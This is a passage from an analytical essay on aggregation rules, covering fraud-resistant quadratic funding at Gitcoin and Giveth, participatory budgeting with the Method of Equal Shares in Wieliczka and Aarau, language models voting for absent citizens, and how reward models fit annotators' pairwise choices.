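This result assumes that donors treat q as fixed. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) explains that, in practice, Gitcoin waits until a round closes, calculates every project's full match, and scales the matches to add up to the pool. So nobody knows q when they donate, and each donation to one project reduces the match for the others. Suppose project A has 100 donors, project B has 10, each donor gives $1, and the pool is $5,000. The full matches are $9,900 and $90, which scale to $4,955 and $45. If an attacker lists a third project and gives it $1 from each of 100 false accounts, A and the sham project get $2,489 each and B gets $23. Because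 the pool is fixed, the sponsor spends no more than before, and the sham project's match comes out of the honest projects' matches.

Scaling also doesn't make small frauds unprofitable. Buterin and colleagues calculate that when q is one tenth, an attacker needs more than ten accounts to profit. But they leave out the part of the formula that passes the donations on to the project. With that part included, two accounts are enough, because giving $100 from each brings the project $220.

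Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, found that the matching pool in Gitcoin's early rounds ran out quickly, partly because donors spread small gifts over many projects. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) studies a variant in which the organisers keep the donations for later rounds and distribute only the pool, so a project could receive less than its supporters gave.

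### Discounting pairs of donors

We can multiply out the square in the formula and subtract the donations, which leaves the match as a sum over pairs of donors:

match = sum over all pairs of 2√(cᵢ × cⱼ)

A project with one donor has no pairs and gets no match. A project with a hundred donors who each give $1 has 4,950 pairs, each worth $2, for a total match of $9,900. If two conspirators each give $1 million to a project they own, their one pair earns a full match of $2 million. In a fixed pool, that would leave almost nothing for anyone else.

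Buterin's *Pairwise coordination subsidies* therefore discounts pairs who give to the same projects, a method known as pairwise-bounded matching. For each pair, let T be the sum of √(cᵢ × cⱼ) over all the projects in the round. The pair's match for every project is then multiplied by

M / (M + T)

where M is an amount that the organisers choose. Across all projects, the pair's total match is 2MT/(M + T), which is always below 2M.

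Suppose M is $10. Two people who each give $1 to one project have a T of 1, so their match falls only from $2 to $1.82. If they each give $100, it falls from $200 to $18.18, and even if they each give a million dollars, it stays below $20. The rule works well against a few conspirators with a lot of money, but much less well against many small accounts, because each pair gives so little that the discount barely applies. The attacker with 100 accounts giving $1 each would still get $9,000, down from $9,900.

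A commenter on Buterin's post objected that the rule would penalise people who support all the same climate projects because they care about the climate. Buterin accepted that the rule discriminates against strong preferences more than plain quadratic funding does, but argued that close-knit groups already have social pressure and other ways to cooperate, so they need the subsidy less. He also pointed out that splitting gifts across projects doesn't worsen the penalty. If two people each give $1 to each of ten climate projects, the total match is the same as if they had each given $10 to one.

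### Discounting groups of donors

Gitcoin had seen many small accounts support the same project. One example in its *Leveling the Field* (2024) is Crypto Babes Club, which received 207 donations from wallets created at around the same time. The wallets gave similar amounts, and none gave to any other project. Gitcoin says that weaker projects had also attracted donors by promising kickbacks or free tokens. Pasquini found a significant amount of reciprocal backing. Project teams may have traded donations to raise each other's match, but people who work in the same field may also admire each other's work.

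An obvious remedy is to treat donors with the same giving pattern as one donor, which Gitcoin calls putting them "under the same square root". A hundred such donors who give $1 each then count as a single gift of $100 and get no match. According to Miller and colleagues, Gitcoin dropped a version of this because attackers could make every false account look different by having each one give a small amount to a different set of other projects.

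Connection-oriented cluster matching (COCM), which Miller and colleagues designed for Gitcoin, compares overlapping groups instead. The groups can be departments in a company or neighbourhoods in a city. Gitcoin first looked for data on which events its donors had attended and which organisations they belonged to, but only about 20 percent had published any such records. It settled on the donations themselves, so that everyone who gives to a project belongs to that project's group. A donor's weight in a group is the share of their total giving that went to that project. The match is then

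match = sum over all groups g and h of √(A × B)

where A is what the members of g who are not in h gave to the project, and B is what the members of h who are not in g gave to it. Each gift is first multiplied by the donor's weight in the group.

Suppose Ana gives $1 to a software library and $1 to a wallet, while Ben gives $1 to the library and $1 to a map. To calculate the library's match, the formula compares the wallet's group, which contains Ana, with the map's group, which contains Ben. Each person's $1 to the library has a weight of one half, so this pair of groups adds √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 to the sum. The sum counts the pair in both orders, so the match is $1, compared with $2 under plain quadratic funding. If Ben had given to the wallet instead of the map, he and Ana would have been in the same groups, and the library would have received no match.

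The table shows how much the rules differ for a project with 100 donors who each give it $1, before scaling to the pool.

| What else the 100 donors do | Plain quadratic funding | Pairwise-bounded, M = $10 | COCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9,900 | $9,000 | $0 |
| Half give $1 to one other project, half to another | $9,900 | $8,629 | $50 |
| Each gives $1 to a different other project | $9,900 | $9,000 | $4,950 |

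The donors in the first row could be one person's false accounts or 100 strangers who care about only one thing, and COCM as published gives them nothing in either case. In the second row, 100 people from two camps earn only about as much as eight unconnected donors would under plain quadratic funding.

COCM also makes false accounts more expensive to disguise. If 100 accounts each give a cent to a different project besides the attacker's, their weights in those groups are tiny and the match is only about $98. To get the $4,950 in the last row, the attacker has to give as much to other projects as to their own.

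Gitcoin runs a milder version. Miller's forum post *Updates to Cluster Mapping / Matching!* explains that the software reduces a project's match where its donors are similar to each other, using a score for how close each donor is to each group. The score is the chance that a random walk starting at the donor ends at that group. The walk moves to one of the donor's groups, then to a member of that group, and then to one of that member's groups, following the weights at each step. For example, if Cara gives only to the wallet, and the wallet's one other donor splits their giving equally between the wallet and the map, Cara's similarity to the map's group is one sixth.

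An earlier design was harsher because it took an extra square root of a donation wherever groups overlapped. Gitcoin's groups overlapped so much that the extra square root applied to almost every donation, and projects ended up with nearly equal amounts. Miller and colleagues had proved that under this design a group could not make its match grow in proportion to its donations. They gave up that guarantee because staff and organisers couldn't see how nearly equal amounts rewarded good projects.

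### The case against treating donors as selfish

Altruism is another reason for discounts, besides fraud. Miller and colleagues prove that quadratic funding overfunds a project whenever its donors also care about each other, because the match already makes up for selfishness. In the first example, if each of the 100 people valued the benefit to each of the other 99 at 1 percent of their own, each would give $3.96 instead of $1. The project would receive $39,601, almost four times the best amount.

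In a fixed pool, that excess comes out of other projects' funding. Miller and colleagues give an example in which one project benefits two people and another benefits one person who has many friends. The friends get nothing from the second project but donate for that person's sake. With enough friends, the second project receives almost the whole pool, although the first does twice as much good.

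In simulations with 25 donors in five groups, COCM came closer to the best possible result than plain quadratic funding at every level of mutual concern tested. But Gitcoin uses COCM to divide a fixed pool, and the simulations don't show that it does this better, because they covered a single project with an unlimited match.

Organisers liked COCM. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer organisers, and all of them thought it distributed money better than plain quadratic funding, which several had called a popularity contest. The sample is small, and one of the researchers worked part-time for Gitcoin while designing the final version of COCM. But organisers were free to choose the old rule, and 32 of the 38 rounds that ran on Gitcoin after COCM arrived in late 2023 used COCM or a blend of the two.

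Half of the eight also worried that COCM gave people less reason to take part, since an extra donor no longer guaranteed a larger match. One raised the more serious problem that people who have watched projects deliver round after round may independently decide to support the same ones, and COCM would then penalise them for agreeing.

### Caps in the 2025 software rounds

A flat cap is much simpler, since it limits the total match a project can receive and ignores who gave. Organisers usually redistribute anything above the cap to the other projects. The cap limits what a fraudulent project can take, but the same limit applies to popular honest projects.

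Two software rounds in October 2025 combined a cap with COCM. They were part of GG24, which Gitcoin says distributed over $1.8 million by several methods, including Deep Funding. Giveth, the donation platform that ran both rounds, describes the rules in *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025). It matched only donations above $1 from people who had passed an identity check by Human Passport, which estimates how likely an account is to belong to a distinct real person. The first round had $200,000 for developer tools and capped each project at 5 percent, or $10,000. The second had $100,000 for shared standards, infrastructure and analytics, and capped each project at 15 percent, or $15,000.

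Ten projects in the first round reached the cap, so together they took exactly half the pool. Dividing $10,000 by the match per donor that Giveth published gives the number of donors for each:

| Capped project | Match per donor | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Human Passport | $16.56 | 604 |
| Blockscout | $60.61 | 165 |
| Revoke.cash | $102.04 | 98 |
| Dappnode | $140.85 | 71 |
| snekmate | $158.73 | 63 |
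| rotki | $181.82 | 55 |
| Protocol Guild | $208.33 | 48 |
| eth.limo | $212.77 | 47 |
| Ethereum Attestation Service | $238.10 | 42 |
| DeVouch | $344.83 | 29 |

Human Passport had about 21 times as many donors as DeVouch and received the same match. The cap fixes the match at $10,000 for all ten of these projects, so their match per donor depends only on how many donors they had. A higher match per donor therefore can't be a sign of a more diverse group of donors here, although Giveth describes it that way. The cap also hides how much more than $10,000 each project would have received, so the table can't show whether COCM had already reduced Human Passport's lead.

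In the second round, the highest match was $10,913, so the 15 percent cap of $15,000 made no difference. The first round had a 5 percent cap and 48 of the 64 projects, and the second had the other 16, so both caps were 2.4 times an equal share of the pool. The first cap mattered more because support in that round was more concentrated.

The uncapped results are more informative about the discounts. Hypercerts Foundation received a match of $10,312 with 23 donors, while Superchain Eco received $10,047 with 82. Their donors may have given different amounts, but a gap that large in the match per donor suggests that it mattered a good deal who the donors were.

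A cofounder of Recon, a project in the first round, asked why its match was so low. Recon ranked 5th in money raised and 13th in number of donors, but 28th in matching money. Giveth replied that only nine of Recon's donations, together worth about $150, had qualified for matching. Four of the nine came from people who had given only to Recon, and COCM sharply reduces the effect of such donors. The cofounder thanked Giveth and didn't pursue the complaint.

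COCM probably wasn't the main reason for Recon's low ranking, since the eligibility rules had already excluded all but nine donations. Giveth didn't suggest that the excluded donors were fake, and some may not have completed the identity check. A project that brings in people from outside the blockchain world is likely to lose more donors to that check.

Giveth also searched by hand for false accounts that had passed the identity check, and found that excluding them made no practical difference after it applied COCM. This suggests that COCM had already removed most of their influence, or that there were few of them. The result does not show how many genuine donors COCM also discounted.

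The rounds also gave COCM little evidence of which communities donors belonged to, because the average donor supported few projects. According to Giveth, 1,286 donors made 3,042 donations, or about 2.4 each, compared with 4.7 in Gitcoin's round a year earlier. The donors gave $36,657 in total against $300,000 in matching funds. Each donated dollar therefore brought an average of about $8 in match, enough to make even a modest manipulation worthwhile.

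### A larger round in 2026

In April and May 2026, Giveth used a similar design to distribute a much larger pool to projects that improve Ethereum's security. EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026) reports that 3,934 people made 13,805 donations to 134 projects. The round again used COCM and a 5 percent cap, which came to about 31.9 ETH, Ethereum's currency. It also guaranteed every eligible project at least a third of an ETH, which the organisers funded by deducting proportionally from projects above that floor. The top project, the emergency response service SEAL 911, received about 31.2 ETH, so it may have reached the cap and then lost a little to pay for the floor.

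Three other projects under the SEAL name were also among the top ten. A cap on each project doesn't limit an organisation that runs several, so four projects could together have received up to 20 percent of the pool. To limit concentration, the organisers would need to apply the cap to whoever controls the money and decide when two projects count as one organisation.

The organisers also gave recognised security experts four times the normal weight in the matching calculation. Of the 200 recognised experts, 172 donated. The multiplier addresses a problem other than fraud, which is that honest donors may know little about security tools. But it also makes an expert's account more valuable to anyone who wants to buy influence, and it moves the result away from what the wider group of donors prefers.

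To discourage projects from passing donations around, the rules in Giveth's donor guide matched only "first-touch" money, which excludes funds that a project has received and then donated again. This addresses the most obvious form of reciprocal backing, but two teams can still agree to support each other with money from other sources.

### When a real community looks like a fraud

Gitcoin argues that it hardly matters whether the donors to Crypto Babes Club were real, because even if they weren't bots, "they'd still be really misaligned with the larger community." This argument is different from wanting to prevent fraud. Two hundred real people with an unusual interest are the kind of minority that quadratic funding was supposed to help, since Buterin and colleagues criticised majority voting for neglecting small groups.

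Suppose 100 deaf people each give $1 to the only project in a round that makes captioning software, and give to no other project because none is useful to them. Their donations look just like those of 100 fake accounts. Under COCM as published, the project would get no match, however much its users need it. Buterin's reply about close-knit groups applies only if these people know each other and can organise, but they may be strangers.

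Gitcoin acknowledges that COCM can be hard on new projects and those with a highly focused community, and advises against using it in tight-knit groups. It also advises projects to encourage their donors to support other projects. The deaf donors could recover some of their influence by each giving a dollar to something they don't care about. One organiser whom Miller and colleagues interviewed welcomed this effect because it brings in more donations. But donors then have to misreport their preferences to regain influence, which makes the donations a worse record of what people want.

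Whether the discount is worth this loss depends largely on the identity checks. If one person can easily open 100 accounts, a strong discount is better than none, because otherwise the attacker takes money from every honest project, including the captioning software. If the checks are reliable, the remaining argument for a discount is that donors who care about each other give too much. That is a good reason to discount friends and colleagues, but a much weaker reason to discount strangers who happen to want the same thing. Organisers could then blend COCM with plain quadratic funding. If they gave each half the weight, the 100 deaf donors would keep half of their full match before scaling.

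Organisers could also measure the harm by contacting a random sample of donors whom COCM had discounted and checking how many were real people acting independently. For the 2026 round, Giveth published a dashboard that lets anyone change the settings and see how the results shift, as Giveth's *A Month Focused on Ethereum Security* describes. The dashboard can show which projects lose money under COCM, but organisers would have to check the donors to learn whether those losses were deserved.

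None of these rules corrects for wealth. A donor who can spare $100 has ten times the weight of one who can spare $1, even if both care equally, and a dialysis patient who can't afford to donate has none. Participatory budgeting can avoid this by giving every voter an equal budget of public money.

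## What does participatory budgeting show about limiting each voter's influence?

Participatory budgeting began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in the late 1980s and is now especially common in Poland. Residents usually propose the projects and then vote on them. *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (MacRae, 2025) describes a popular park in Kraków that exists because of such a vote. Polish law requires every major city to spend at least 0.5 percent of its annual budget this way, according to *Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, 2023).

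Each city has to decide how much influence one voter can have, and it sets that limit partly through the ballot and partly through the rule that turns ballots into a budget.

### What the ballot allows

Under the most common format, k-approval, each voter approves up to k projects, and the city funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. Someone who cares about only one project does best by approving only that project, but their vote for it counts no more than a mild supporter's.

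People who like several projects have a reason to vote tactically. Suppose a city has $400,000 and each resident may approve two projects. A swimming pool costs $200,000 and is certain to win. A playground, a garden and a reading room cost $100,000 each and are tied for the remaining money. A resident who likes the pool best, then the playground, then the garden should vote for the playground and the garden, because the pool will win anyway.

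Goel, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2020), in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting*, attribute this problem to ballots that limit the number of projects when the city has to limit their total cost. In knapsack voting, each voter instead chooses projects that fit within the whole budget. The resident above could choose the pool, the playground and the garden, which together cost exactly $400,000.

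Goel and colleagues mainly analyse a version in which a city can fund part of a project and each dollar of each project receives votes separately. Suppose three voters divide $10 among three projects as (4, 5, 1), (3, 5, 2) and (0, 0, 10). The first three dollars of project 1 have two votes each, and the fourth has one. All five dollars of project 2 have two votes each. The first dollar of project 3 has three votes, and the second has two. Funding the ten dollars with the most votes gives (3, 5, 2).

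Apart from ties, this is the utilitarian rule discussed earlier. It therefore heavily favours majorities, but it is strategyproof if voters judge a budget by its total distance from their ideal.

The guarantee is only approximate when a city must fund each project fully or not at all, and it doesn't cover groups of voters who coordinate their votes. Suppose the budget is $2. Two voters want both dollars to go to project A, a third wants $1 each for B and C, and a fourth wants $1 each for D and E. If everyone votes honestly, A gets the full $2. But if the third and fourth voters both vote for B and D, those projects tie with A, and a favourable tie-break gives each of them $1 for a project they wanted.

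Point voting lets people show how strongly they feel. In Częstochowa, each voter divides ten points among the projects. Someone who cares about only one project can give it all ten, and someone who likes five equally would give two to each if voting honestly. Honest voting is clearly best for the first voter, but the second could do better by moving points away from projects that are sure to win or lose.

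Goel and colleagues tested knapsack voting by asking people who had just cast an official k-approval vote in a US city to try it. In four elections, the average winning project cost 15 to 27 percent of the budget under k-approval and 10 to 18 percent under knapsack voting. The volunteers may not have been typical, since only 7 percent of voters took part in Boston and 30 percent in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Knapsack voting took a little more effort. When Boston made it official the next year, the median voter took 86 seconds, compared with 61 for k-approval on a ballot of the same length.

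In an experiment described in the AEA RCT Registry, university students in Zurich tried six voting formats and preferred ranking projects or distributing points over plain approval. They may not have found these formats easier, since Faliszewski and colleagues cite laboratory work in which approval was the easiest to use.

### An equal share for every voter

Even a well-designed ballot can leave a large minority with nothing if the city then simply counts votes. Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*, propose a rule that limits how much of the budget each person's vote can direct. It works as follows, with approval ballots:

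1. Divide the budget equally among the voters. The money is imaginary, and each person's share can pay only for projects they approved.
2. Set aside any project whose supporters don't have enough money left to pay for it.
3. From the rest, fund the project with the highest effective vote count, and split its cost as equally as possible among its supporters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the supporters of every remaining project have too little money.

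The effective vote count is the project's cost divided by the largest amount that any supporter has to pay. If a project costs €25 and one of its three supporters has only €5 left, the other two pay €10 each, and the count is 25/10, or 2.5. The supporter who is short of money counts as half a vote, and one who had spent everything would count as none. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* says such voters count for less because they have already got something they wanted.

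Suppose 100 voters share a budget of 100,000, and every project costs 20,000. Sixty voters approve all the northern projects and 40 approve all the southern ones.

| | Votes for each project | Supporters' combined share | Funded by counting votes | Funded by Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern projects | 60 | 60,000 | 5 | 3 |
| Southern projects | 40 | 40,000 | 0 | 2 |

Each voter starts with a budget of 1,000. The 60 northern voters pay 333 each for their first project, and after three projects they have nothing left. Every other northern project then has an effective vote count of zero, so the southern voters can buy two projects, with each voter paying 500 per project.

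The method also works when voters give projects points. Supporters then pay in proportion to the points they gave, until their money runs out. If two people give a project 8 points and 2 points, they pay 80 and 20 percent of its cost. A strong preference therefore counts for more, but it uses up more of the voter's share, so exaggerating support for one project leaves less money for others. No voter can spend more than their share. If the five stakeholders who compared a dialysis clinic with a park used this rule, the patient could put at most a fifth of the budget towards the clinic, whether they valued it 5 or 999 times as much as the park.

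Equal Shares is not strategyproof, because voters can leave a safe project off their ballots and let others pay for it. Suppose four residents share a budget of 400. All four want a park that costs 200. Two also want a skate ramp that costs 130, and the other two want benches that cost 100. If everyone is honest, each pays 50 for the park. The ramp's supporters then have only 100 left between them, so the city builds the park and the benches. If one ramp supporter leaves the park off the ballot, the other three pay about 67 each for it. The ramp's supporters now have about 133 left, enough to buy the ramp, while the other two residents can no longer afford the benches.

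### What happens to the unspent money

Voters' shares often go unspent because the groups supporting the remaining projects are too small to fund them. In the Polish elections that Faliszewski and colleagues studied, Equal Shares on its own would have spent an average of 32 percent of the money in citywide votes and 50 percent in district votes. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) reports an average of 45 percent. Cities therefore need a second rule, called a completion rule, to spend the rest, and it can determine which projects win.

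Suppose the split between north and south is 65 to 35. The northern voters buy three projects and have 5,000 left, the southern voters buy one and have 15,000 left, and 20,000 of the real budget is unspent. If the city gives the 20,000 to the project with the most votes, the result is four northern projects and one southern. The city could instead raise everybody's share little by little, rerunning the purchases each time and stopping before the winning projects cost more than the real budget. The southern voters can afford a second project once shares reach 1,143, while the northern voters would need 1,231 for a fourth, so the result is three northern projects and two southern.

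This second approach, called Add1, raised average spending to 98 percent citywide and 88 percent in districts. Faliszewski and colleagues recommend using Add1 first and then spending any remaining money on the projects with the most votes.

### Wieliczka and Aarau

The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use Equal Shares, in April 2023. It had 1 million zł (about €220,000) for environmental projects, and 6,586 residents voted, each approving as many of the 64 projects as they liked. Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023*, recalculated what the same ballots would have produced under ordinary vote counting:

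| | Equal Shares | Counting votes |
|---|---|---|
| Winning projects | 30 | 23 |
| Voters who got none of the projects they chose | 18% | 28% |
| The same, among voters who chose two or more | 9% | 15% |
| Average number of a voter's choices that won | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Longest distance from any home to a winning project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

The team included the method's inventors, but these are simple counts. However, a recalculation assumes that people would have proposed the same projects and voted the same way under the other rule.

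Add1 had to raise each voter's share from about 151 zł to 313 zł to spend the money. This gave voters a total of 2.06 million zł in imaginary money, more than half of which went unspent. As a result, their influence on what the town built was far from equal, even though they all had the same amount to spend.

One of the losing projects was an educational path that cost 100,000 zł. Many of its supporters had also approved a more popular green-space project and paid towards it. After that project and five others were funded, the path's supporters had 93,900 zł left.

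Aarau, in Switzerland, tried the method two months later with a budget of CHF 50,000. Each voter divided ten points among at least three of the 33 projects, so nobody could give a favourite more than eight. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,703 people voted and 17 projects won, compared with 7 if the city had counted points. Five districts gained projects and none lost any.

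The third most popular project, a "paradise" for wild bees, did not win. About 34 percent of voters gave it points, but it cost 40 percent of the budget, so their original shares together couldn't have paid for it. Something similar happened in Świecie, a Polish town that used the method that September. Its second most popular project needed 36.6 percent of the budget and had 24.4 percent support.

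The researchers surveyed Aarau's residents before and after the vote, but only 252 people completed both surveys and voted. Among them, the share who preferred Equal Shares to vote counting rose from 54 to 80 percent, and the share who found it fairer rose from 45 to 89 percent. Pournaras and colleagues treat this as evidence that the results caused the change in opinion. But people judged a simple invented example in the first survey and the real winners in the second, so part of the change may come from the different question.

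Other answers were less favorable. About 53 percent said they understood how the method picks winners, and only 41 percent thought it fair that popular projects can be hard to fund. *Stadtidee*, the city's own final report (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), puts average support for using the method again at 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10. The city had hoped for 5,000 voters, and its staff found the method hard to explain. I read these results as showing that most participants accepted the rule, a weaker endorsement than the 89 percent suggests.

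Aarau also told proposers in advance that cheaper projects would need fewer votes. The average proposal asked for 14 percent of the budget, about half the usual figure in 345 earlier elections elsewhere. The cities differ in many ways, so the announcement may not explain the gap. But if it did change what people proposed, recalculating results from old ballots would not capture that effect.

### Recalculating past elections

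Ballots from past elections can be used to check whether Wieliczka was unusual. Faliszewski and colleagues built Pabulib, an open archive of more than 650 elections, and compared the rules in seven Polish cities. If all of Warsaw's projects had competed for one citywide budget, 16 percent of voters would have had none of their chosen projects funded under vote counting, compared with 6 percent under Equal Shares. Equal Shares would also have funded 43 percent more of the average voter's chosen projects, but the total money going to those projects would have been 13 percent lower, the largest such loss in any of the seven cities.

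These gains depend on whether the comparison rule accounts for cost. When Faliszewski and colleagues ranked projects by votes per złoty instead of total votes, ordinary counting did nearly as well as Equal Shares. Much of vote counting's weakness therefore seems to come from ignoring prices, which a city could correct without giving each voter a share of the budget. But that correction wouldn't help the southern voters in the earlier example, because all the projects there cost the same.

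Many cities already protect local minorities by giving each district its own budget, but this can backfire. In 2021, Warsaw residents could vote for new plants along Modlińska Street as a citywide project or new pavement there as a district project. The plants were cheaper and got more than twice as many votes even within the district, but the pavement won because it competed for a different budget. Equal Shares protects groups of any kind, and the city doesn't have to decide in advance which groups matter.

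The archive also suggests that detailed ballots add little under Equal Shares. When the researchers replaced people's points with plain approvals in four cities, 78 to 87 percent of the spending stayed with the same projects. Under citywide vote counting, only 39 to 42 percent did.

### How much tactical voting is there?

In Wieliczka, 3,328 people, just over half of the voters, chose a single project although they could have chosen all 64. Some may have left off projects they expected to win anyway, to save their share of the budget. Others may have come only to support a neighbour's proposal or their child's school. Democracy Technologies, an online publication, reports that schools are so good at mobilising parents that they can dominate these votes. The ballots look the same in either case, so we can't tell from them how many people voted tactically.

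Voters in Wieliczka did have something to gain by leaving a popular project off their ballots. One project cost 50,000 zł, and its supporters had 49,998 zł left in their shares of the budget. About half of them had also paid roughly 200 zł each towards the popular green-space project. If one of those voters had left the green-space project off the ballot, the supporters would have had the missing 2 zł. The extra winner would have pushed total spending over the million, so the town would have had to lower everyone's share, and it isn't clear which projects would then have won. Nobody could have planned for a gap of 2 zł, but it is much easier to guess which projects will win without one's support.

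A better test would compare ballots with what people privately want. Aarau's researchers linked survey answers to votes, but for only 252 people. If 5 percent of them voted tactically, that would be about 13 voters, and ordinary changes of mind could hide them. A city could also tell a random half of its voters which projects were likely to win, and see whether that half supported those projects less. With as many voters as Aarau had, and a project with one-third support, this would reliably detect only drops of about six percentage points or more. Some people might also switch to the likely winners, which would hide the tactical votes.

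### Language models in place of absent voters

People who stay at home have no share at all. Several research groups have asked whether a language model could vote for them.

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, gave six models descriptions of real Aarau voters, including their age, politics and attitudes to different kinds of project, and had the models fill in ballots. They measured how often a model and the person it represented agreed when comparing two options. Agreement averaged under 6 percent for the real ballot of 33 projects, compared with 28 percent for a short practice ballot and 84.5 percent for US national elections with two candidates. The models included GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are far behind current models, so newer ones may do better.

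When the researchers combined the ballots, the winners matched much better, at about 70 percent under Equal Shares and another proportional rule. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fair voting rules are resilient to AI errors. But Equal Shares already gives stable results, because cheap projects need few supporters. When the researchers removed 80 percent of the voters without replacing them, 84 percent of the winners stayed the same. The two percentages measure slightly different things, but they give little reason to think that a full set of simulated voters is a better guide than a fifth of the real ones.

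The models restored up to 50 percent more of the lost agreement when they replaced only people likely to stay away, such as those with little interest in politics, than when they replaced people at random. However, all these "absent" people had in fact voted, which let the researchers check the models' answers, and residents who never vote may want different things.

*LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025) tests whether a model can infer missing preferences from demographic and contextual clues. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) studies repeated votes, where software can learn a person's lasting preferences and vote on their behalf when they miss a round. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) uses models to predict each project's total votes, rather than individual ballots, from an earlier election in the same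 city. These totals could help officials draw up a shortlist, but they can't replace ballots under Equal Shares, because that method depends on which projects share supporters.

Simulated voters are a kind of prior, and could be a very strong one. If a model had voted on behalf of the 3,300 people Aarau hoped for and didn't get, it would have directed about two thirds of the money. Any error the model made about everyone would not cancel out, however many ballots it filled in. A city worried about low turnout in some districts could more simply give the people who do vote there a larger starting share, an option Faliszewski and colleagues mention.

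### Fair shares or more votes served

Proportionality lowers the total number of wins even in the simple example. Five northern projects give 60 people five wins each, or 300 in total. Three northern and two southern projects give 180 wins to northerners and 80 to southerners, or 260 in total. The total falls by 13 percent, but the 40 southerners get something instead of nothing. That seems a good trade for local amenities that everyone's taxes pay for.

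The tradeoff is worse when the best use of the money is one large project. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) finds that Equal Shares is likely to drop expensive projects that rank among the four most popular. If a town needs a flood barrier, a herb garden in every district won't protect it from flooding. Proportionality also makes little sense when voters agree on the goal and disagree only about what works. If 60 percent of informed voters think one barrier design will hold and 40 percent prefer another, spending 40 percent of the money on the second design is not fair to anyone.

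The same distinction applies to AI systems that divide money. Under Equal Shares, a Deep Funding juror who wrote 999 could direct no more than one juror's part of the budget. But Deep Funding asks jurors to estimate what each project is worth to Ethereum, and a juror who is wrong about that has no claim to a part of the budget. Equal Shares would suit a fund that asked users which projects they wanted.

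Attention is a closer match. Suppose a platform has room for ten statements at the top of a discussion, and each takes one place. A fifth of the participants could fill two places with statements they agree on, even if everyone else preferred others. Readers who aren't interested in those two statements would lose a few seconds.

Rules for a model's behaviour differ from budget projects because they bind everyone. If 60 percent of people want short answers and 40 percent want thorough ones, a constitution can't sensibly include three rules for brevity and two for length. Equal Shares doesn't let voters oppose a project, so it treats an unwanted one as harmless apart from its cost. A personal setting could satisfy both groups, but if one rule must apply to all users, the designer needs a procedure that also counts objections.

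The lack of a veto also limits what false accounts can do. Fifty of them among 1,000 real voters would control about 5 percent of the budget, money meant for real voters, but they couldn't block anything directly. Under group-aware consensus, the same fifty might block any principle they chose. Aarau prevented false accounts by checking each voter's social security number, which few online platforms could ask for.

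## What changes when people's choices train a reward model?

A city can divide its budget between groups that want different things, but an AI developer usually trains one language model for everyone. Anthropic asked people for rules for its public constitution, but developers rarely do this. More often, they fit a reward model to annotators' choices between pairs of answers and train the language model to score well on it. Even if developers don't think of this fitting as an aggregation rule, it is one, because it combines many annotators' preferences into a single score for each answer.

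### From choices to rewards

The standard fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Two options of equal strength each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a gap of ln 4, or about 1.39, gives the stronger option an 80 percent chance. Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most likely, which become the rewards.

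Fitting a reward model's scores to people's choices can fail when there are few comparisons. Suppose answer A beats answer B in all three comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of that result is 68 percent if A's score is 2 higher than B's, and 98 percent if it is 5 higher. A larger gap always fits better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Adding one imaginary win for each answer makes the tally 4 to 1 and the best-fitting gap ln 4. This is Laplace smoothing, with the result expressed as log-odds instead of a probability.

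Another remedy is to penalise large strengths. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared strengths to the quantity the fit minimises, because otherwise there may be no best fit. This is equivalent to a normal prior on each strength, with mean zero and variance 1/λ. If λ is 1 and A wins three comparisons out of three, the fitted gap is 1.29, which predicts that A would win 78 percent of the time.

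A working reward model can't store a separate strength for every answer, because it has to score answers nobody has compared. It is typically a language model modified to output one number, and it uses the same internal parameters for every score. Sharing parameters lets the model apply what it has learned to similar answers, but can also make it override a unanimous preference. Suppose a reward model could detect only length, and everyone preferred a 100-word answer to a 200-word one, but a 1,000-word answer to both. The best fit would reward length, so the model would score the 200-word answer above the 100-word one, reversing everyone's preference between the two. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that failures like this can occur under a wide range of fitting methods when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

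### A prior on behaviour

If the developer trained the language model only to maximise reward, it could drift a long way from the model it started as. The usual training objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

average reward − (1/β) × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved. The developer chooses β, and a larger β makes drifting cheaper. If training finds the best possible solution, then

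new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(β × reward)

This has the same form as updating a prior on evidence, with the starting model as the prior. The table shows how often the trained model would give answer A instead of B when the reward gap is ln 4.

| β | A's share if the starting model gives A 10% of the time | A's share if it gives A 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 80.0% |
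| 2 | 64.0% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The drift penalty can't replace smoothing. If the reward gap is infinite, A's share is 100 percent at every penalty strength β, unless the starting model never gives A. Real training stops before any gap becomes infinite, but an exaggerated gap still pushes the model too far toward A.

The prior from imaginary wins weakens with each real comparison, but the prior from the starting model keeps its influence however many people vote. The figures in the table would be the same if A won 80 percent of a million comparisons. Only changing β would give the votes more weight.

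### What the fit does to disagreement

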